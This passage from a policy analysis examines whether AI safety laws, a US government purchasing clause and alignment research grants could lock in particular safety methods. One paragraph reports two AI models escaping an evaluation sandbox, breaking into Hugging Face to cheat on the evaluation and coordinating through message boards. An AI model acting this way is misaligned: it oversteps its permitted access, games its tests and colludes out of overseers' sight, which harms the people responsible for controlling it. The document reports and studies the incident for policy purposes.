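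Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it takes account of standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model above the compute threshold. SB 53 does not require any particular safety technique.

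Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But the state has no regular way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

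New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, finds transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports in each state's law. The direction of influence is less clear. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, says SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 mirrored a measure that New York's legislature had already approved. New York's governor later signed that measure after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, though it kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

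The convergence lets developers write one framework for all three states, but all three legislatures would have to act to correct a flaw in the common design.

Singer and colleagues give the best argument that SB 53 reduces the risk of lock-in. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies know most about the technology, so California lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the results, which officials can check. If several developers publish different frameworks, the state gets something like a trial of rival approaches at very little cost.

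The quality of the trial depends on details California has yet to settle, such as how much a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years. A detailed template would make frameworks easier to compare but would also encourage every company to describe its work in the same categories. A loose template would let companies describe new methods, but it would also let them make vague promises.

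The people who understand these laws also move between the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined the Californian agency that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves spread expertise that governments badly need, but regulators and the companies they regulate are then likely to share assumptions about what counts as good evidence.

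### Evaluations as the accepted proof

Those assumptions currently centre on evaluations, many of which are meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices try to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. If the model makes little difference, the developer has evidence that releasing it adds little risk.

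If the model does help, the result is harder to interpret, because success in a simulation does not prove that a novice could carry out a real attack. The developer then has to build a harder test or argue that its safeguards are enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this was already happening in early 2026, as models reached the top of the tests that developers had used to rule out dangerous capabilities. One example was a set of tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator, that measures the length of the jobs an AI system can complete.

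In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI staff later said the models had also worked together through message boards. The incident exposed another weakness of laws that require evaluation before release, which is that they do not prevent harm during the evaluation itself. A model's score is also weak evidence if the model is trying to cheat.

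Evaluations are still a reasonable choice for lawmakers, because they are the best evidence that developers can produce today and neither interpretability nor formal proof can yet replace them. The EU's code also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, so a test that every model passes should not meet that standard for long. The risk is that if a better kind of evidence appears later, it will have to compete with evaluations that already have auditors, software and legal recognition.

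### Auditors and templates

An industry is forming around these requirements. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work much like accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko (2026) in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

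METR (2025) published a template outline for a safety framework, with a key showing which parts come from the EU's code. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company manages the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by their tested capabilities.

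An outline is easy to change. Audit firms are a more serious source of lock-in because their staff, tools and reputations depend on a particular kind of test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers should have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry should set standards for who qualifies. Outside review would fill the largest gap in SB 53. But if the standards require experience with today's evaluations, a group with a new way of examining models would have trouble qualifying. Requiring independence, access and general technical skill instead would reduce this risk.

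Companies have also begun to ask for more rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the Hugging Face break-in it urged California to go further and require developers to monitor models for dangerous actions during training and testing, and to strengthen security. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the break-in, but OpenAI had also just built such safeguards itself, at what it called great cost. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by both safety and protecting its lead. If California agreed, SB 53 would for the first time require a particular safety approach, monitoring, which OpenAI already uses.

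### What "state of the art" means

The EU's code avoids naming methods partly by referring to the state of the art. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says signatories will often need to use "at least the state of the art". A less advanced method is acceptable only if it conclusively rules out the risk.

This wording should work against lock-in, because a duty to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve. If one developer finds a better test, the others will have a harder time defending the old one. California's furniture test, by contrast, kept the same pass mark for decades.

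The difficulty is deciding what the state of the art is. If regulators judged it by what the leading companies do, those companies would set their own standard. The code tries to prevent this by defining the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", its term for what developers themselves accept as best. To apply that definition, officials need to know about methods the leading companies do not use, but much of the relevant research takes place inside those companies. SB 53 offers less protection because it refers directly to industry consensus.

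Industry practice can also get weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A regulator who judged frameworks against those of the industry's most careful companies would have had a lower standard after that change.

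There is no sign so far that the EU's code or SB 53 has shut out a rival method. Developers subject to both still fund interpretability research, and it is too early to tell what companies would do without the rules. The cost of switching to another kind of evidence would be moderate now and will grow with the audit industry.

### Compute thresholds: a rule that dates quickly

The compute threshold shows how quickly a technical choice in an AI law can become outdated, although it is not itself a safety approach. Lawmakers wanted to cover powerful models without burdening small firms, and developers can measure computation before a model is finished, when its capabilities are still unknown. In 2025 computation was a sensible proxy for those capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in an earlier analysis that outside estimates put only a few models above California's threshold, which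 was roughly what lawmakers wanted.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ at about 110 billion parameters and California's threshold of 10²⁶ at about 1.1 trillion.

A capable model can also stay below the EU's threshold under this formula. In a "mixture of experts" design, each token passes through only part of the network. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters at a time would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text, less than half the threshold. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives this design as one reason computation is a weak measure of risk. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one.

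By December 2026, California's figure of 10²⁶ operations was out of date. That month Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had access to the training records. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a company clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts those stages, so the two figures are comparable.

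Most of that year's Claude models therefore fell outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although according to a reply to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic still published system cards for models such as Claude Opus 5, so the public lost little in this case, but a less willing developer could have published nothing.

Kaplan attributes the result to better algorithms. The amount of computation also doesn't reflect differences in what later training achieves. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models. The models were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

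Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁶/3*ᵗ* after *t* years. The requirement would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the tenfold difference between the two thresholds, in about 2.1 years. If it fell to a sixth each year, this would take about 15 months.

California decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the break-in outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). The compute threshold may not be the only reason, because under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if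 it causes death or bodily injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that. In the EU, the same break-in was reportable, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable there.

Anthropic accepted SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it endorsed the bill in 2025. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that would mainly burden others.

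How long an outdated threshold lasts depends on who can change it.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Can officials add a model below it? | Yes, if its capabilities justify it | No |
| Can a developer above it argue for an exemption? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member governments object | The state legislature |
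| How long does a change take? | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Usually until the January after the governor signs the bill |

The EU's arrangement is more flexible. The Act directs the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and no new law is needed. Until the Commission does, it can add individual dangerous models that fall below the threshold. But it still has to notice the problem and decide to act. California's furniture bureau had a similar power over its fire test for decades without using it.

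In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it recommends a lower threshold on the first deadline, and legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will take effect on 1 January 2028. At the assumed rate of progress, developers would by then need only a third of the computation they needed when the department chose the threshold. A two-thirds vote in both houses could bring the change into force immediately.

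## The US government's contract clause for language models

The EU's code and California's SB 53 apply to developers whether or not a government is their customer. A contract clause binds only firms that want to sell to the government, but officials can write one without waiting for a legislature. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for agencies across the US government, wrote one for large language models in 2026. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

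Most of the clause protects government data. It also lets agencies test a supplier's model, requires suppliers to report weakened safeguards, and overrides supplier terms that conflict with it. These provisions could favour some safety approaches over others, although the government is a small customer for the largest developers.

### The order and guidance behind it

The clause originated in a dispute about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires truthful answers to factual questions, with uncertainty acknowledged, and the second prohibits slanting answers towards an ideology.

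In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by writing the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies were also to ask suppliers for a usage policy, a system card or similar description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. The office did not prescribe a training method, so suppliers could choose how to pursue neutrality.

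Most safety researchers work on aims other than political neutrality, but GSA first built its tests and penalties to enforce neutrality, then applied some of them to safety.

### Three versions in seven months

The first widely debated draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March 2026. It would have banned foreign AI and made a contractor responsible for every company that provided, ran or licensed the AI it used. It would also have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbidden the system to refuse a request because of a supplier's own policies.

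The second draft, in June, dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found it stricter than the first only on neutrality. The June draft would have required contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the two principles, while the March draft required only commercial efforts.

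Companies sent most of their objections in August. GSA received more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia complained that publishers of open models might have to accept duties although they never saw government data. A coalition of government suppliers said that contractors who only operate a model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

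GSA released the final text at the end of September. The table compares the three versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI, or uses it to perform a GSA contract | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature |
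| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | Full compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| How long the government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time, with no stated end |
| What a supplier may owe for removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage that GSA sets in advance | Up to 25% of the affected order |
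| Which other firms must comply | Every AI provider in the supply chain | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Critics were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with *‘Hallelujah’*, which Will (2026) used as a headline. She thought the changes showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected far fewer harmful effects but warned that an official could still use the vaguer wording to pressure a supplier.

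Some of the old requirement remains. Suppliers must hand over documents and test methods connected with the principles if the government asks, and agencies may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows what that phrase covers.

GSA took seven months to correct much of what its critics complained about, while California's furniture bureau took about 28 years to act on contrary evidence. Legal form explains part of the difference. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that lasts until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. This makes mistakes easy to undo, but it also lets a later official bring back the March wording nearly as easily.

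### What a supplier has to do

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and AI features in office software, provided government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply when a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

A supplier must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure its model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". This is close to a performance rule, though it gives no measure of success.

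A supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days if it finds that a material change has weakened the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or made its answers less truthful or more biased. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and the harm the evaluation found.

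Under a separate procedure for retiring a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The overlap helps a buyer discover that a new version has lost a safeguard the buyer relied on. The requirement is modest by commercial standards, since Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026.

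For agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which sources it consulted and which model handled the task. The clause states that this record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This caution is useful because an auditor could otherwise treat the log as proof of what the model was trying to do. If a system lacks a required function when the contract begins, the supplier may develop it on a best-effort basis, which makes it somewhat easier for suppliers with unusual designs to comply.

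### Fully open and open-weight models

GSA distinguishes two kinds of open model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, has public parameters, so anyone can download and run it, but its training code and data stay private. A fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, also has public architecture, code and datasets.

Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to the makers of fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The practical effect of this distinction is unclear, because a company that posts its weights online and never handles government data is not a subcontractor under the clause's definition.

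One safety argument for treating public training data and public weights differently is that outsiders can search the data for poisoned examples or check whether the model learned from the documents its maker describes. They cannot do this with weights alone, although weights are enough for much interpretability research.

But open weights also make it easier to change safety methods. An agency that runs such a model on its own computers can retrain it or put a different filter around it without asking the developer. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that open models protect users from dependence on one provider. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, since it sells the chips that people run these models on, but the point holds for safeguards too. But anyone else who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards.

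### How large a customer the government is

Defence contracts give a rough idea of the government's size as a customer. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion by the end of that year. If the department had spent the full $200 million with OpenAI in twelve months, that would have been about 1% of the company's revenue at that rate.

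This estimate is crude because it leaves out civilian agencies and sales through cloud companies, and because the contract ceiling may be far above actual spending. Civilian sales brought in very little at first, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off Anthropic's usage prices and requires no minimum purchase.

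A buyer with a share near 1% is far too small to change what a market supplies when other customers want something else. The Department of Defense failed to do so with Ada and the Orange Book, even though it was a much more important customer for software then than it is for AI now. But a small buyer can still influence a product if other customers don't mind the change.

Suppose the government accounts for a share *g* of a developer's revenue, and the developer would lose a share *x* of its other sales by adapting its only model to the government's wishes. If refusing would cost it all its federal sales, adapting pays when *g* is greater than (1 − *g*)*x*, or when *x* is less than *g*/(1 − *g*). With *g* at 1%, adapting pays if the developer loses less than about 1% of its other sales. With *g* at 12%, roughly California's share of the American population, the limit is almost 14%. Furniture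 buyers could not see the treated foam and seldom objected to it, which helps to explain how one state's test spread so far.

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the same product. But an AI supplier can cheaply make a separate version for federal users by adding filters or written instructions. Changes made in training seem harder to confine to one group of users, since the Chinese models kept their political refusals in Japan. The clause is therefore more likely to influence the rest of the market if suppliers meet it through training.

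Revenue may also understate the government's influence. Developers have sold to the government at nominal prices, presumably because they value the endorsement and hope for larger contracts later. And losing federal work could ruin a contractor that sells mainly to the government.

### When a safeguard changes

The seven-day notice could discourage a supplier from replacing one safeguard with another. Suppose its current filter blocks 95% of requests for help with chemical weapons and 90% of attempts to extract private data, while a new filter would block 99% and 85%. The supplier may reasonably consider the new filter an improvement, since the chemical weapons requests are more dangerous, but a cautious lawyer would advise sending the notice because the privacy guardrail would be weaker.

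A supplier that keeps the old filter has no such duty. If people learn to evade the filter, so that it blocks only 70% of dangerous requests, the supplier has changed nothing, and the wording does not clearly require a report. The clause therefore makes replacing a safeguard slightly more burdensome than keeping one that has become less effective.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the notice. The supplier does not need permission to make the change, and the duty does not delay the new filter, because the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the weakening. If the supplier tested the filter properly, most of the paperwork should already exist. The larger risk is that the government suspends the product in response to the notice.

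Suppose a notice carries a 5% chance of losing a year's federal sales. A developer that earns 1% of its revenue from the government would expect to lose 0.05% of its revenue, which is unlikely to determine how it trains a model. A contractor that earns 60% would expect to lose 3%, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a better filter. Such contractors mostly build on other companies' models, so the clause is more likely to lock in the filters and settings around a model than the way the model is trained.

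A small change in wording would remove much of this bias. GSA could ask for notice whenever a safeguard's measured performance falls for any reason, and let suppliers report gains and losses together.

### A test with hidden questions

The government may run automated tests of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety, and of any other factor it chooses. Contractors must make their best efforts to provide the tools for these tests. The tests apply to the product as federal users receive it, with its filters and settings in place. A filter can therefore help a supplier pass, which it cannot do under China's standard.

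Chinese providers write their own test questions, whereas GSA's March draft let the government keep its questions and methods secret. The draft also classed them as government data, which suppliers may not use to improve their models. The June draft required disclosure only if the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a supplier.

Secret questions are harder to train for, and a model has more trouble recognising a test that arrives among ordinary requests. But secrecy also means that suppliers may lose contracts without knowing how the government will judge them. The June draft limited this risk by requiring written notice and a chance to correct the fault before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government could reduce the risk further by publishing what a test measures and how it is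 scored, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

Suppliers can optimize for even a secret test if the government tells them their scores. They can make changes and keep those that raise the next score, and over time they would learn what the test rewards without seeing the questions. As with China's tests, suppliers would get no credit on an automated test for a proof or an explanation of the model's internal workings.

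The clause sets no pass marks, so this danger is smaller than in China for now. Agencies also have different needs, and a tax office and a weapons laboratory might sensibly run different tests. The danger would grow if GSA gave every agency the same tests and suppliers began to advertise their scores.

### Limits on use and the dispute with Anthropic

Some developers try to make AI safer by forbidding certain uses. These limits leave the model unchanged but keep it away from tasks where a mistake would be intolerable or that the developer thinks are wrong. Purchasing terms threaten this approach more directly than they threaten any other, because the customer can insist on different terms.

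Early in 2026, the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the dispute as part of the background to the March draft. That draft's licence for any lawful purpose closely resembled the department's demand.

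The department had a serious argument. Elected governments and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier's private rules have no such authority. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not stop working because its maker disapproves of a mission. But the law changes slowly and may permit a use the technology is not ready for. A manufacturer that knows its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

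The March draft would have extended the department's position to GSA's other customers. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, thought any limits on lawful government use in suppliers' standard terms would probably have had no effect under the draft. Pullin and colleagues counted the licence and the ban on refusals among the biggest practical concerns for contractors whose AI platforms had built-in content moderation or safety guardrails.

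The draft would also have treated safety approaches unequally. It forbade refusals based on a supplier's policies, but stated that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could apparently have kept a refusal that the model learned in training. Developers who wanted to keep a safeguard would therefore have had a reason to train it into the model, whether or not it worked better that way. No other provision in any version of the clause would have favoured one method over another so plainly.

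GSA removed that language in June and limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. The final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's usage policies and terms of service, but only where they conflict with it. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would rarely conflict with a contract for drafting letters but might well conflict with a military contract, where the outcome would depend on what the buyer had written into the order.

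By October 2026 civilian agencies could buy Anthropic's models again under a new agreement, but it does not settle the Defense Department's demand. Anthropic's return suggests that the government failed to keep out a supplier for insisting on use limits, at least outside defence. Other developers still saw that such limits can lose a company government business, and a smaller company with more of its revenue at stake might have dropped them.

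### Safety reviews as a condition of sale

The GSA clause does not require anyone to review a model for dangerous capabilities before an agency buys it. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making safety reviews a condition of federal contracts. The Commerce Department already has an organisation that could carry them out, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the center's predecessor test their models before and after release. Those agreements are voluntary, and a developer can decline to sign one without losing a federal sale.

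Tying reviews to contracts would give the center more leverage and add the regular checks that SB 53 lacks. It would also make the center's methods a requirement for selling to the government. A start-up with unusual safety evidence would need the center to understand that evidence before it could win its first federal customer. Approved-supplier lists have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The contract should require an independent review of stated risks and let the developer propose how to show that it has controlled them.

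Which models the government reviews could matter more than which tests it uses. White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this might change as the technology advances. If agencies could buy only reviewed models while that policy stood, they could not buy open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to inspect and replace.

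## Public grants for alignment research in the UK and the US

A research grant can affect a safety method much earlier than a contract clause, which affects methods that suppliers already use or could soon adopt. The method may still amount to a few papers and a handful of people who understand them. A small sum can then matter a great deal, for the same reason that five early purchases can determine which technology wins in Arthur's model.

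### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched a fund for this research, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. The fund began with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. The total is now £27 million, with about a fifth (£5.6 million) from OpenAI.

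More than 800 teams applied. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants averaged about £450,000, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists the eleven research areas the fund covers. Five are branches of mathematics or economics, such as complexity theory and game theory. The other six include interpretability and AI control, which looks for ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Neither this list nor AISI's announcement of the awards, which mentions fields such as learning theory and cognitive science, shows how the £27 million was divided. Many of the projects would also be hard to assign to one method.

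The projects AISI chose to describe are varied. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training procedure whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also describes a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system and a study of what data would capture people's honest preferences.

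Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for work on Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai had thought better suited to public funding. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it shows that the field is small and that the people best able to advise a funder often seek funding for their own work.

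UK AISI said it deliberately chose topics for its research agenda that other safety researchers underrate. It also acknowledged that the agenda was more detailed in some areas because its own teams had worked on them, such as debate and other ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two of the seven advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, have stated a preference for methods with provable guarantees. Applicants could guess from this which proposals would get a knowledgeable reader. But AISI also invited projects outside the listed topics, so the agenda favours particular approaches only mildly compared with China's pass marks.

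A bigger problem for the people funded may be a lack of further support. In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected other academic grants. A single round can hardly entrench a method, but it can train people in one and then leave them without support, much as the Department of Defense encouraged firms to build highly secure computers and then bought something else.

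### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

Britain's other programme, Safeguarded AI, is larger and much narrower in scope. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research that others would not, put £59 million into it. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety.

To see how such a guarantee works, suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank near 20°C by halving the difference between the tank's temperature and 20 every minute. The tank starts within 5 degrees of the target and is damaged at 10 degrees away. Since the difference never grows, it can't reach 10. The difference is a certificate, meaning a quantity that starts low, never rises, and would have to be high for anything to go wrong. For a power grid run by a neural network, finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier.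 AI systems can therefore search for certificates while people rely only on a small, trusted checker.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the description behind it. If a valve sticks and the temperature no longer changes as described, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the tank. Critics of the Orange Book made a similar complaint about proofs that covered a system's design but not its code.

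ARIA's first plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy supply. For the second part, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered one organisation a grant of £18 million, 31% of the whole budget.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025, so nobody received the award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think he would more likely than not choose no winner. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. A colleague asked why they did not simply stop, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

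ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than open access to a chatbot, but according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its work. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on this is less likely than before. She now describes the programme's goal as making society more resilient.

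This looks like the opposite of lock-in. About a year and a half after publishing its plan, ARIA dropped the original purpose of nearly a third of the budget and publicly explained why. The change was also easy to make because ARIA had not yet signed the contract. If it had picked a winner a year earlier, an organisation would have hired staff for an £18 million project and had strong reasons to defend it.

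ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical proof, the method it had started with. It changed who would write the proofs and what they would be about, but didn't reconsider whether formal proof was the right approach to safety. That isn't necessarily a fault. Slow proofs held back the Orange Book's highest class, and AI may remove that obstacle. A method can become worth trying again when circumstances change, but someone has to keep working on it until then.

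Ammann also says openly in her plan that she wants the tools to spread. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases, and to SQL, the language that developed around it. ARIA wants one common foundation in which people can express many kinds of model, because committing to a single modelling language would limit what they could use it for. The foundation is a bet on category theory, a branch of mathematics. ARIA is deliberately trying to create increasing returns to adoption. If the foundation succeeds, researchers and companies will build on it after the programme ends in 2027, each making it more useful to the next.

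### The American programme

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The plan's stated reason was that experts often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake (Breaking Defense).

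The result was AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants published in June, set five challenges in interpretability. Researchers were to:

- find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, well enough to predict them;
- trace failures that appear only after many steps, without looking inside the model;
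- automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones;
- explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions;
- judge scientific results from AI systems that know more than the judges.

This is a broad use of the word. The second challenge rules out examining internal activity, which is what interpretability researchers usually do, and the fifth is about evaluation. This breadth makes it less likely that all the money will go to a single technique.

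According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, each project lasts 12 months, and first-round projects could each have a budget of up to $1.5 million. A new call follows about every six months, and a university may submit only one proposal per call. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, 129 institutions had joined but no project was active.

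| | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | AISI (UK) | ARIA (UK) | DARPA (US) |
| Money | £27 million in all | £59 million in all | Up to $1.5 million a project in the first round |
| Methods | Eleven research areas, others welcome | Mathematical models and proofs | Interpretability, control and robustness at first |
| Commitment | One round so far | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | 12-month projects, new calls about every six months |

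### How a grant could outlast its money

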